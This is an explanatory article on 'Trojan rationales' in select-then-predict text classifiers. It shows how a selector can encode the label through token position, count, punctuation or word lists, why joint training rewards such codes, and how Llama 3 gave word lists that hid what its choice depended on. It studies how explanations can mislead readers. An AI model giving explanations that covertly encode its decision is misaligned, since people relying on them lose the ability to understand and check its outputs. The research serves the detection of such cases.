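# Trojan rationales: how a selection of tokens can encode the label it is meant to explain

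## Classifiers that select words first and predict from them

In research on text classification, a rationale is a set of words from a text that serves as the explanation for the label a program gave it. A select-then-predict model produces a rationale every time it classifies a text, using two neural networks. The selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks), and the predictor receives only those tokens and outputs the label. A Trojan rationale encodes the label in a way its reader does not expect, for instance through the position or number of the tokens rather than the words' meaning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) introduced the term as "Trojan explanations".

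### One film review, from text to label

Take an invented review of nine tokens, counting the full stop: "The plot drags but the acting is superb." The correct label is positive. The selector reads all nine tokens and computes a probability of selection for each, say 0.92 for "acting", 0.97 for "superb" and less than 0.1 for everything else. From these probabilities the program draws a one or a zero for every token. The resulting list is the mask. If x stands for the review, the mask might be

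m(x) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)

The program then blanks out every token with a zero:

_ _ _ _ _ acting _ superb _

This masked text, written m(x) ⊙ x (where ⊙ means multiplication position by position), is the predictor's entire input. The predictor computes a probability of, say, 0.93 that the review is positive. The model then returns the label "positive" with the rationale "acting", "superb".

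The design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which called the two parts the generator and the encoder. The paper used beer reviews, whose writers give separate star ratings for look, smell and palate. It argued that a model that predicts five stars for look should also be able to point to a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect in about a thousand of the reviews. When the model selected 14% of the text to explain the look rating, 96.3% of the selected words were in sentences marked as discussing look. An attention-based network, which weights words without hiding any, reached 80.6%, and an older classifier built on single words and word pairs reached 38.3%.

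Researchers still build on this design. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a selector draws one mask entry per token and a predictor labels the masked result, much as in 2016. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) builds both parts from BERT, a pretrained language model, and trains them on IMDB film reviews. The model classified 91.2% of the test reviews correctly from 9.7% of their tokens, compared with 91.4% for the same kind of network given the full reviews. *MIL-BERT* (2026), a classifier for documents of any length, also pairs a selector with a predictor.

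### How training reaches the selector

Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. The training data contain texts and labels, and in joint training the programmer adjusts both networks together so that the predictor gets the labels right from few tokens. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective in a general form that covers images and medical records as well as text. With the number of selected tokens as the penalty, it is

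$$\max_{\theta,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\beta(m\mid x)}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid m\odot x)-\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_0\Big]$$

Here y is the correct label, q is the selector, with adjustable weights β, and p is the predictor, with weights θ. ‖m‖₀ counts the 1s in the mask, and λ sets the penalty for each. The two expectations average over the training texts and over the masks the selector might draw for each text.

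Suppose λ is 0.01. For the rationale "acting", "superb" the bracket is ln 0.93 − 0.02, about −0.093. With "superb" alone, the predictor's probability might fall to 0.90 and the bracket to −0.115, which is worse. Adding "the" to the two words might raise the probability to 0.931, but the gain of about 0.001 is smaller than the 0.01 penalty for another token. Training therefore favours the two-word selection.

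Lei and colleagues used squared error instead of the log-likelihood because star ratings are numbers. They also added a second penalty for every switch between selected and unselected words, because they wanted the selection to form phrases. In their experiments on rationale quality, the penalty for a switch was twice the penalty for a selected word. The mask above would therefore get a penalty of ten (two words, four switches), while the phrase "acting is superb" would get seven (three words, two switches). Liu and colleagues keep the penalty on switches, but instead of penalizing the number of selected words, they penalize the distance between the share of the text selected and a target share, such as 10%.

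The predictor learns by ordinary gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the objective and moves the weights in the direction that improves it. This does not work for the selector. A small change in its weights may move a probability from 0.92 to 0.93, but the drawn mask entry stays at one, so the objective does not change and the gradient is zero.

Lei and colleagues got round this with a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. For each review the program draws a few masks, computes the cost of each, and shifts the selector's probabilities towards the cheap ones. The gradient of the expected cost with respect to the selector's weights is

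$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\beta(m\mid x)}\left[\text{cost}(m)\cdot\frac{\partial \log q_\beta(m\mid x)}{\partial \beta}\right]$$

This method differentiates the probability of drawing a mask, which varies smoothly, rather than the mask itself. The resulting gradient estimates are noisy because they rely on a few samples from a huge number of possible selections. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) describe such estimates as generally less stable and slow to converge.

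Later models mostly smooth the choice of tokens. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, introduced HardKuma, a probability distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones and still lets gradients pass. The more common tool is the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to the selector's two scores for a token, one for selecting it and one for skipping it, and converts them into two fractions that sum to one. In the version that Dai and Goebel use, the program rounds these fractions to zero or one before the predictor runs, then calculates the gradient as though it had not rounded them. The derivative at each mask entry thus estimates how the loss would change if that token counted slightly more, and training uses this estimate to update the selector. Dai and Goebel lower a temperature setting from 5 to 0.1 during training,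 which moves the fractions closer to zero or one.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give up joint training. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) do this with a method called FRESH, introduced in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They take importance scores for the words from any convenient source, such as the gradients of an already trained model, and turn them into labels that an extractor can learn from. They then train a separate classifier only on the extracted snippets. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) counts both FRESH and HardKuma as select-then-predict models. For FRESH, it extracts either the highest-scoring tokens, regardless of position, or the best contiguous span as the rationale.

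### What the predictor physically receives

How these models treat the hidden words determines which signals can pass from the selector to the predictor, but descriptions of the models are often vague about it.

Many models put a placeholder at every hidden position. Jethani and colleagues describe a special mask token that never occurs in real input. Liu and colleagues multiply each token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, by its mask entry, so a hidden token becomes a row of zeros. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had already done the same in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*. Dai and Goebel also zero out the vectors, but then add the positional embeddings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. With placeholders, the predictor receives the invented review as nine positions, with content only in the sixth and eighth.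 Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a predictor can recover the complete mask from such an input.

The alternative is to delete the hidden tokens and join the rest, so that the predictor receives only "acting superb". Lei and colleagues define their generator as a mapping from the input to shorter sequences, and the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes the result as a condensed summary of the text. Deletion removes information about where "superb" appeared in the review and how long the review was. The choice of tokens, including punctuation, and their order and number can still act as signals to the predictor.

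In either version, the predictor has to start from the tokens' own vectors. A BERT-based selector also computes a second vector for each token that includes information from the surrounding words. If the predictor used these second vectors, the one for "superb" could contain information about "drags", and hiding "drags" would do little to keep that information from the predictor. Dai and Goebel apply the mask to the original vectors to form the predictor's input.

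### Why people took the selected words to be the explanation

The predictor never receives the unselected words, so they cannot have influenced what it computed. Liu and colleagues call this guarantee "certification of exclusion". In the example, "drags" cannot have lowered the predictor's probability. Attention weights do not provide this guarantee. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note that attention weights do not generally explain predictions faithfully, probably because the network has already mixed the words together before weighting them.

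Jacovi and Goldberg describe how people might use a rationale. Someone disputing a decision could object that the model ignored a relevant word, or that the selected words support a different outcome. A developer could distinguish selection errors from prediction errors. A user who does not know the right answer could decide how much to trust the label by whether the selected words look relevant. These uses all assume that the predictor responds to the selected words for roughly the reasons a human reader would.

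A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, which researchers usually measure by its overlap with words that human annotators marked. It is faithful if it consists of the inputs on which the model relied. A rationale can have one property without the other. Dai and Goebel give the example of a classifier that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report, because the training data were biased. The hospital's name would be a faithful but medically implausible rationale, and they consider it useful because its implausibility warns the reader not to rely on the prediction.

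For faithfulness DeYoung and colleagues propose two scores. Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label on the full text x, let r be the rationale, and let x∖r be the text without it. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)\qquad\qquad\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)$$

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the classifier loses when it sees only the rationale, so a low value is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. The table shows both measures for a sensible rationale and a useless one from the film review, using invented probabilities.

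| Rationale | f(x) | f(r) | f(x∖r) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "acting", "superb" | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| "The", "is" | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

On the benchmark's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues scored rationales from LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by altering the input and observing how the output changes. Averaged over selections of several sizes, LIME's rationales had a sufficiency of 0.093 and a comprehensiveness of 0.187. Randomly chosen words scored 0.330 and 0.058, respectively.

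DeYoung and colleagues did not compute either score for select-then-predict models. They regarded these models as "inherently faithful" because their design makes it known which snippets the predictor used. They checked only how well the selections agreed with human annotations. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the wider literature also accepts a rationale as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input.

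That guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole text before it picks any tokens, so it can classify the text itself and pick tokens that encode its label instead of tokens that are evidence for it. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this danger in 2021, and Dai and Goebel still list it among the limitations of the design.

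## Ways to encode a label in a choice of tokens

A selector that has already classified a text can pass the label to the predictor only through the tokens it selects. The two networks therefore need a code, a rule that maps selections to labels. The table shows five codes applied to the film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb." Within each row, only the selector's label for the review changes.

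| Code | Selection for "positive" | Selection for "negative" | What the predictor reads | Does it survive deletion of the hidden tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | "superb" (last word) | "The" (first word) | Which end of the text has a word in it | In part |
| Count | "The" | "The plot" | One token or two | Yes |
| Arbitrary token | "." | "the" | Which of the two tokens arrived | Yes |
| Vocabulary split | "acting" | "plot" | Which of two word lists the word is on | Yes |
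| Default class | "The", "is" | "drags" | Whether there is a negative word | Yes |

### Five codes on one review

The position code comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which describes a selector that passes on only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. If the model puts placeholders at the hidden positions, the predictor can ignore the word itself and check whether it comes first or last. The last word of this review is "superb", so the rationale looks excellent. If a positive review ended "I saw it with my brother", the selector would pass on "brother". Penalties on long or scattered selections do not rule this code out, because a single word is neither.

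Deletion weakens the position code but does not always break it. The predictor receives only the selected word and must infer which end of the review it came from. Words such as "This" and "The" often open a review and rarely close one, so the inference will often be correct. A code that contrasted the first token of this review with the fifth would fail completely in a model that ignores capitalization, because both tokens would become "the".

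In the count code, the selector passes on one token for a positive verdict and two for a negative one. The predictor can still count them after deletion. Jacovi and Goldberg mention another version, in which selecting more than half of the text signals one of the labels. For the nine-token review, that means five tokens or more. Deletion interferes with this version because it hides the review's original length from the predictor. A model that must select exactly two tokens from every text cannot use a count code.

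The usual example of an arbitrary token code uses punctuation. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that passes on a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example to show how the selector can end up doing all of the classification. The code does not depend on the comma's position in the text, so it still works when the unselected tokens are deleted.

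The table uses "the" instead of a comma because the film review has no commas. This kind of code needs tokens that nearly every text contains, such as full stops and articles. Jacovi and Goldberg add two less obvious signals, the number of capital letters and the distance between dashes. Capital letters can still be counted after other words are deleted, as long as the model distinguishes them from lowercase letters. But deleting the words between two dashes leaves the dashes side by side, so the distance between them is lost.

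A vocabulary split encodes the label in ordinary words. Chang and colleagues picture the vocabulary sorted by how much more often each word occurs in one class than in the other. Words that are equally common in both are in the middle and are not evidence for either label. Suppose "plot" is one of these and occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. If the selector passes it on only when it classifies a review as negative, every "plot" that reaches the predictor comes from such a review, so the word becomes a perfect signal of the selector's classification. The selector can only pass on words that the text contains, so it needs other words from the middle of the list, such as "scene" or "story", for the other 60% of negative reviews.

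This code is harder to notice than one based on punctuation. Someone who sees "acting" next to the label "positive" will probably assume that the reviewer praised the acting, and in this case the reviewer did. But the predictor would have returned the same label even if the review had called the acting dreadful and the selector had classified the review as positive for some other reason.

With the default class, the default label needs no evidence. In Jacovi and Goldberg's description, the selector withholds everything that could support the other labels, and the predictor falls back on the one that remains. If negative words mean "negative" and anything else means "positive", the tokens "The" and "is" are enough to get the film review labelled positive. The selector has to leave out "drags", so it must already have determined that this word does not decide the review's label. Rationales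 for negative reviews look sensible under this code, so a person who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

### How much room a selection offers

A binary label takes up very little of the available room. If the selector may pick any 2 tokens from a text of 20, the number of possible masks is

$$\binom{20}{2}=\frac{20\cdot 19}{2}=190,\qquad \log_2 190\approx 7.6\ \text{bits}$$

A binary label needs 1 bit, and a choice among 20 news topics needs about 4.3. Requiring the selected tokens to be contiguous reduces the number of bits a selection can encode, but not to zero. A single span of 4 tokens can start at 17 places in a text of 20, which gives log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. Without that requirement, choosing 20 tokens from a longer text of 200 allows roughly 1.6 × 10²⁷ masks, or 90 bits.

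Deleting the hidden tokens changes these numbers only slightly. There are 36 ways to choose two tokens from the nine-token film review. If the program deletes the rest and ignores capital letters, some choices become indistinguishable, because "the acting", "the is", "the superb" and "the ." could each start with either "the". That leaves 32 different inputs, which can encode exactly 5 bits instead of about 5.2.

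These are upper limits. To use all 7.6 bits, the selector and predictor would need a separate meaning for each of the 190 masks. For a binary label, they only have to divide the masks into two non-empty groups, one per label. There are 2¹⁹⁰ − 2 ways to do this, about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷, not counting codes that also use the words. A developer cannot list and forbid that many codes. The mask itself carries information unless the selector uses the same one for every text.

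### A black box behind a counting rule

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build a complete model around such a code. The construction has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, c′, on the full texts. It is a black box, so nobody can say why it returns a particular label.
2. Define a selector, s′, that runs c′ on the text. If c′ returns "positive", s′ passes on the first word. If c′ returns "negative", s′ passes on the first two.
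3. Train a predictor, c, to reproduce the label from c′ using only the words that s′ passed on.

For the film review, c′ reads all nine tokens and returns "positive", s′ passes "The" to c, and c returns "positive". The predictor only has to learn to tell one word from two. Since c′ reads the whole text, the chain loses no accuracy. If c′ labels 91% of reviews correctly, a predictor that counts without error does too, using one or two opening words that usually have nothing to do with the film's quality. The rationale is still the predictor's only input, as the select-then-predict design requires.

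Anyone who read a few dozen of these rationales would notice something was wrong, so Zheng and colleagues describe a disguised version. The selector still runs c′, but it now passes on the three most positive words in the text if the verdict is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. It ranks words by how close their vectors are to those of the words on a ready-made positive or negative list. For the film review, a positive verdict might yield "superb", "acting" and "is", and a negative verdict "drags", "but" and "plot". Both sets fit their labels but don't show why c′ reached its verdict, which could have depended on the length of the review or the name of an actor.

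Anyone who inspected this model would still find a complete classifier inside the selector. Zheng and colleagues propose to remove it by distillation, a standard technique in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. They would train a single new selector, s, to choose the same words that c′ and s′ choose together. The finished model then consists of s and c, the ordinary select-then-predict design. The black box is no longer a separate part, but s has learned to do the same job.

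Restricting the information in the words left out does not rule out a code, because it does not control which of the selected tokens the predictor uses. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* requires the remaining words to be much less informative than the rationale. It argues that a selector that passes on only a signal must leave the real evidence behind, where a second predictor could use it to find the label. Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector can meet this requirement by passing on the evidence together with the signal. For the film review, it could send "The" as the signal and "acting" and "superb" as the evidence, while the predictor still only checks whether the second word of the text is present. The added words would even make the rationale look better.

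Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to the selector. If people could follow how it chooses words, they would recognize the hidden classifier and reject the model, but if they cannot, they have no more reason to accept the rationale than an unexplained label from c′.

### When a rationale is a Trojan

Jacovi and Goldberg define a Trojan by the reader's expectations and list three types that can occur in many tasks. In a highlight signal, the mask alone encodes the label, as in the position and count codes. An arbitrary token mapping assigns tokens to labels by a rule that makes no sense to the user, such as one based on punctuation, capital letters or a split vocabulary. The third type is the default class.

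Because the definition refers to expectations, the same rationale can be a Trojan for one person and not for another. Someone who takes a lone full stop as a statement about the film's content will misread it, but someone who knows the code won't. Whether a rationale is a Trojan also depends on the task. Exclamation marks are reasonable evidence that an email is spam, so few people would be surprised by a spam filter that counts them, but they would be surprised by a model that used the same count to sort news stories into topics.

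Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways that users may reasonably understand the rationale of a select-then-predict model. Users may take it as a summary, made before anyone has decided on the label, that contains what the decision requires, or as evidence that supports a decision already made. A full stop that stands for "positive" is neither of these, even though it determines the predictor's output. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that a definition based on perception is difficult to turn into a formal test, and that the list of possible codes is endless.

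### The dominant selector

A selector can also control the outcome without a strange code. Jacovi and Goldberg call this case the dominant selector and illustrate it with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their example, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed" is, partly because "disappointed" also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". The selector has also learned to imitate human-written rationales, which avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. It therefore reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

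A made-up example shows why the predictor learns to rely on this encoding. Suppose 60% of all reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative, but 90% of those that also contain "Iran" are. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when "Iran" is also in the text, the predictor receives the word only from reviews that contain both. It learns to answer "negative" with a probability of 0.9, although "disappointed" by itself would justify only 0.6. If someone replaced "Iran" with "Hawaii", the model's answer would change to positive, even though "disappointed" would still be in the review.

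A reader would not find the rationale strange, because "disappointed" is a negative word and the predictor treats it as one. A Trojan rationale contains the real basis of the predictor's output in a form that the user misunderstands. When the selector is dominant, the user understands the word correctly, but the reason for the decision is elsewhere in the text. The disguised model of Zheng and colleagues has a dominant selector, because its predictor responds to sentiment words that the selector picked to fit an earlier verdict.

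Jacovi and Goldberg describe the process as a hidden chain of predict, select and predict. Their second example is a long, mixed review of a book holder that two fictional models both label positive. One model's rationale is the single word "nice", and the other's consists of phrases from across the review. If a customer asks whether the book holder's sturdiness affected the result, there is no way to tell from "nice" alone, because the selector may have used the sturdiness before choosing that word. The design does not guarantee a reliable answer from the longer rationale either, though it seems safer, because that model's selector could also have predicted the label before choosing the phrases.

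### A definition that does not depend on the reader

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem using only the selector and the data. In one of their examples, a program explains whether a patient has pneumonia or a common cold. It selects the patient's height if the whole record points to pneumonia, and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but the choice between them reveals the answer.

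Let v be a set of positions in a text x, and let x_v be the words at those positions. Let E_v equal 1 if the selector chooses exactly the positions in v, and 0 if it chooses any others. With m(x) as the mask (Puli and colleagues write it e(x)), this is

$$E_v=\mathbf{1}[\,m(x)=v\,]$$

A rationale that shows the words a at the positions v conveys two facts. The text has those words there, so x_v = a, and the selector chose exactly those positions, so E_v = 1. The selector is encoding if the second fact provides information about the label y that the first does not. In symbols, y and E_v are dependent given the words:

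$$y\not\perp\!\!\!\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

This must be true for some set of rationales with probability above zero, but not necessarily for all rationales.

Puli and colleagues prove that the definition is equivalent to two conditions, which must hold together:

$$P(E_v=1\mid x_v=a)\neq 1$$

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=0)$$

The first condition means that you can't tell from the selected words alone that the selector would choose them. The second means that, among texts with the same words at those positions, the label's probability depends on whether the selector chose those words.

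The counting model meets both conditions when v is the first position and a is "The". Many reviews start with "The", and the selector stops there in some and adds a second word in others, so the first condition holds. If the hidden classifier makes no mistakes, the label is positive whenever the selector stops after "The" and negative whenever it continues. If half of the reviews that start with "The" are positive, knowing that the selector stopped there raises the probability of "positive" from 50% to 100%, so the second condition holds too.

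A selector that chooses the same positions in every text does not encode the label, because it fails the first condition. A selector that chooses between the first and second word based on something unrelated to the label, such as whether the text has an odd number of letters, fails the second condition, so it does not encode the label either.

The definition also covers dominant selectors. Puli and colleagues imagine two kinds of film review. One kind reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was" followed by "good" or "not great". The other reads "The movie was" followed by "not great" or "terrible", and then a remark that the day was not great. If all four versions are equally common, three of them have "terrible" as their fourth word, and two of those three are negative about the film, so "terrible" in that position indicates a negative review with a probability of two thirds. If a selector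 checks the description of the film and selects "terrible" only when that description is negative, the selection indicates a negative review with a probability of 1, even when "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

A selector can encode the label whether or not the predictor uses the extra information. For example, a selector that passes on the first "the" for one label and the second "the" for the other encodes the label, even if deleting the unselected tokens makes the two selections identical to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg find that the masks of trained models partly reveal the models' decisions, but they caution that this alone does not prove that the predictors use this information.

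### Reasonable selectors encode too

Consider a selector that always picks the word with the strongest sentiment, using a fixed ranking in which "superb" is stronger than "drags". Many people would consider this a sensible way to explain the label of a film review. To apply the definition, imagine 100 reviews whose third word is "drags", with these invented numbers:

| The rest of the review | Does the selector pick "drags"? | Reviews | Negative |
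|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger word | Yes | 60 | 48 |
| A stronger positive word | No | 25 | 3 |
| A stronger negative word | No | 15 | 14 |
| All 100 reviews | | 100 | 65 |

The first condition holds because the selector sometimes picks "drags" and sometimes doesn't. The second holds because 80% of the reviews in which it picks "drags" are negative, compared with 42.5% (17 of 40) of those in which "drags" is the third word but isn't picked. A person who knows only that the third word is "drags" should put the probability of a negative review at 65%. Learning that the selector picked it raises the probability to 80%, because the rest of the review then contains nothing as strong as "superb". The selector is therefore encoding, although nobody designed it to send a signal. If "superb" is at the top of the ranking with no ties, the selector picks it wherever it occurs, so its selection gives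 no information about the label beyond the word itself. The selector as a whole still meets the definition because of the cases with "drags".

A related case, which Puli and colleagues call marginal encoding, arises when one part of the input determines which other part matters. A doctor might use troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, to decide whether a cardiac scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient with chest pain. An explanation that shows the chosen image but not the troponin result leaves out the reason for the choice. In their small mathematical model of this situation, a coin toss decides which of two binary inputs agrees with the label 90% of the time. If the first input is 1, the label is also 1 with probability 0.7. Knowing that the selector picked the first input raises this probability to 0.9, because the choice reveals the result of the coin toss.

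They found the same pattern when they asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to label short reviews and list the words it had relied on. One review read "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." The model listed only "hollow", which most people would probably have accepted as a good explanation. When the second sentence instead told the reader to reverse the adjectives, the model listed only "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for every word on which the selection depended. Llama 3 is not a select-then-predict model, but its choice of words concealed information in the same way.

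The formal definition is therefore much broader than the idea of a Trojan. It covers the counting rule, which raises the probability of the label from 50% to 100%, and the strongest-word rule, which raises it from 65% to 80%. The definition does not separate serious cases from mild ones, but Puli and colleagues also measure how strong the dependence is and use this measure to build a detection score. They consider even mild cases a defect, because a reader may wrongly conclude that the unselected words had no influence.

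A selector can vary its choice from text to text without encoding anything. For example, it could pass on every word from the start of the text through the first one on a fixed list of sentiment words. The selected words would always show why the selection ended where it did, so the first condition would fail. For the film review, this selector would pass on "The plot drags" but leave out "superb", the main evidence for the correct label.

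## Why joint training permits the code, and models that learned one

Joint training scores a selection by the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label and by the penalty for the selected tokens. Neither depends on whether the selected words mean anything to a reader.

### Why a code scores higher than evidence

The table uses the same penalty of 0.01 per token to compare three ways to handle the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb." The probabilities are invented. Those for the two codes assume that the selector classifies almost every review correctly and that the predictor has learned what each selection stands for.

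| What the selector passes on | Probability of "positive" | Its logarithm | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "acting", "superb", as evidence | 0.93 | −0.073 | 0.02 | −0.093 |
| "superb", because the last word means "positive" | 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.01 | −0.011 |
| Nothing, because an empty selection means "positive" | 0.999 | −0.001 | 0 | −0.001 |

Both codes beat the honest rationale because a few words usually contain less information about the label than the whole text does. A predictor that relies on the words' meaning can't recover the missing information, but one that decodes a signal receives the label the selector inferred from the whole text. A code therefore scores better on the objective whenever the selector classifies well. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* similarly concludes that any model of this design is at risk if its selector can guess the label accurately.

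Penalties on the shape of the selection can even favour a code. With the weights that Lei and colleagues gave to words and switches, selecting a single token in the middle of the review incurs a penalty of five, while selecting only the first or last token incurs a penalty of three if the edges of the text don't count as switches. A code that uses the first token for one label and the last for the other therefore has the lowest penalty of any non-empty selection. A code can also meet the target share that Liu and colleagues use exactly. If the target is 10% and the review has 100 tokens, the selector can pass on ten adjacent tokens, from the first half for one label and from the second half for the other.

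### At the optimum, one token is enough

Jethani and colleagues prove how little a jointly trained model needs to select. Suppose an input has D features, which for a text are its tokens, and belongs to one of K classes. Their first lemma has three conditions:

1. The input determines the label, so two identical texts never have different labels.
2. There are no more classes than features (K ≤ D).
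3. The penalty grows with every additional feature selected.

Under these conditions, a model that maximizes the joint objective selects at most one feature from any input. The lemma also assumes that the selector makes a separate yes-or-no choice for each feature and that a placeholder marks each hidden feature.

The proof works by counting masks. An input with D features has one mask that selects nothing and D masks that select a single feature, which is enough to give each of the K classes its own mask. The selector can work out the class and choose the matching mask, and the predictor can then name the class with certainty, so no pair of networks can predict better. If a model used a mask with two features, swapping it for an unused mask with one feature or none would lower the penalty without making the predictions worse, so such a model is not at the optimum.

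A code for two labels needs only two masks, and the nine-token film review has ten that select at most one token. The code that uses the fewest tokens on average selects none for the more common label and one for the other. If the labels are equally common, the average rationale contains half a token.

The lemma limits only the number of tokens selected. Once the predictor can infer the label from the mask, selecting "superb" as the single token scores no higher than selecting "The". A model that selects real evidence might also find one decisive word in every review, but it would then be penalized for a token every time, while the code is penalized only half the time.

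Real labels often break the first condition. Two people may both write "Not bad, I suppose" and give the film different ratings, so the best that a classifier can do is to state a probability. In a further lemma, Jethani and colleagues show that a mask can transmit this probability too. Each mask works as an index into a table of probabilities that the predictor has memorized. If the table has N entries, the code needs at most J tokens per text, where J is the smallest number for which

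$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\binom{D}{i}\;\ge\;N$$

The left side counts the masks that select J tokens or fewer. The table needs 101 entries to give the probability of "positive" to the nearest percentage point. A review of 200 tokens has 201 masks that select at most one token, so one token is enough. The nine-token review has only 46 masks that select up to two tokens, but 130 that select up to three, so it needs three.

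This second result is weaker than the first because it shows only that such a code exists, not that the code maximizes the objective. A coarser table might gain more from lower penalties than it loses in accuracy.

### When texts vary in length

Both lemmas concern inputs with a fixed number of features, such as images that all have 784 pixels, but a code for texts has to work in both short and long ones.

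When placeholders mark the hidden positions, the selector can easily encode two labels by selecting nothing for one and the first token for the other. This works in any text that contains a token. More classes need more positions. For 20 news topics, the selector could leave the selection empty for one topic and pick a different one of the first 19 tokens for each of the others. An eight-token headline has only nine masks with at most one token, so the selector would have to pick two tokens for some topics.

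If the program deletes the hidden tokens, a lone token no longer reveals its position. The selector can still encode two labels in every text by selecting either no token or one. One token is not always enough for more than two labels. With 20 topics, it is enough only if its identity indicates the topic, and the selector may not find the right word in a given text. Otherwise the selector has to encode the topic in the number of tokens it selects, which takes up to 19.

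A model that must always select at least one token cannot use the empty mask to encode a label. With two labels, it could still use the count code or the arbitrary token code, both of which work even when the unselected tokens are deleted.

### What training reaches

Sufficiently flexible networks would reach the optimum with perfect training. But gradient descent starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, so it may end far from the optimum.

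Jethani and colleagues used another lemma to measure this gap. It applies to data structured as a decision tree, where each branch uses a distinct set of features. Some features only determine which branch applies, as troponin does in the example of the patient with chest pain. According to the lemma, the best selector leaves these features out.

The proof compares a selector that includes these deciding features with one that omits them. Since every branch has its own set of features, the predictor can infer the branch from the selection. Both models predict equally well, but the one that omits the deciding features receives a smaller penalty. The proof covers only these two selectors, so a code with an even smaller penalty may exist.

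Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets, each with eleven numerical features. In one, the label depends on the first two features if the eleventh is negative and on the next four otherwise. At the optimum, a jointly trained model should never select the eleventh feature. Three jointly trained models selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. For one of them, INVASE, Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimization. Another, L2X, can select up to a fixed number of features without a penalty for each, so it may have had room for one that it didn't need.

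Images of handwritten digits gave equally mixed results. One model encoded 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none, and L2X classified digits from a single pixel. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit. All three were trained on the same kind of objective, but only some came close to the codes it rewards.

Training often fails to find a code, probably because real evidence is useful from the start. "Superb" is more common in positive reviews however badly the selector chooses, so the predictor can use the word immediately. A new code doesn't help until both networks have adapted to it. The type of label may also matter. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that codes are less likely when a model predicts a numerical rating, as in Lei and colleagues' 2016 experiments, because ratings give the selector more detailed feedback than two classes do.

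### How selection creates a correlation

Liu and colleagues explain how a code can start even when the data contain no misleading patterns. Let T be a pattern that has nothing to do with the label Y, such as a full stop, and let g be the selector with its current weights. In the data, T provides no information about Y, but it may do so among the selections that g makes:

$$P(Y=1\mid T)=P(Y=1)\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(Y=1\mid T,\,g)>P(Y=1)$$

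An invented example with 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all of which contain a full stop, shows how this can happen:

1. At first, a full stop reveals nothing, because half of the reviews that contain one are positive.
2. The untrained selector happens to pass on a full stop from 60 positive and 40 negative reviews. Of the rationales with a full stop, 60% now come from positive reviews. Of those without one, 40% do.
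3. The predictor trains on these rationales and learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.6 if it receives a full stop and 0.4 if it doesn't.
4. In a positive review, passing on the full stop now raises the probability of the correct label from 0.4 to 0.6. In a negative review, leaving it out does the same. The selector's weights move in both directions at once, and the counts shift to, say, 80 and 20.
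5. The predictor adjusts its probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. This increases the reward for the signal, so the selector separates the two groups further.

The reviews never change. The fourth step requires the selector to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, which it can learn to do because it reads the full text. Early accidents like this can leave the two networks stuck with a bad choice of words, which is one way a code can develop.

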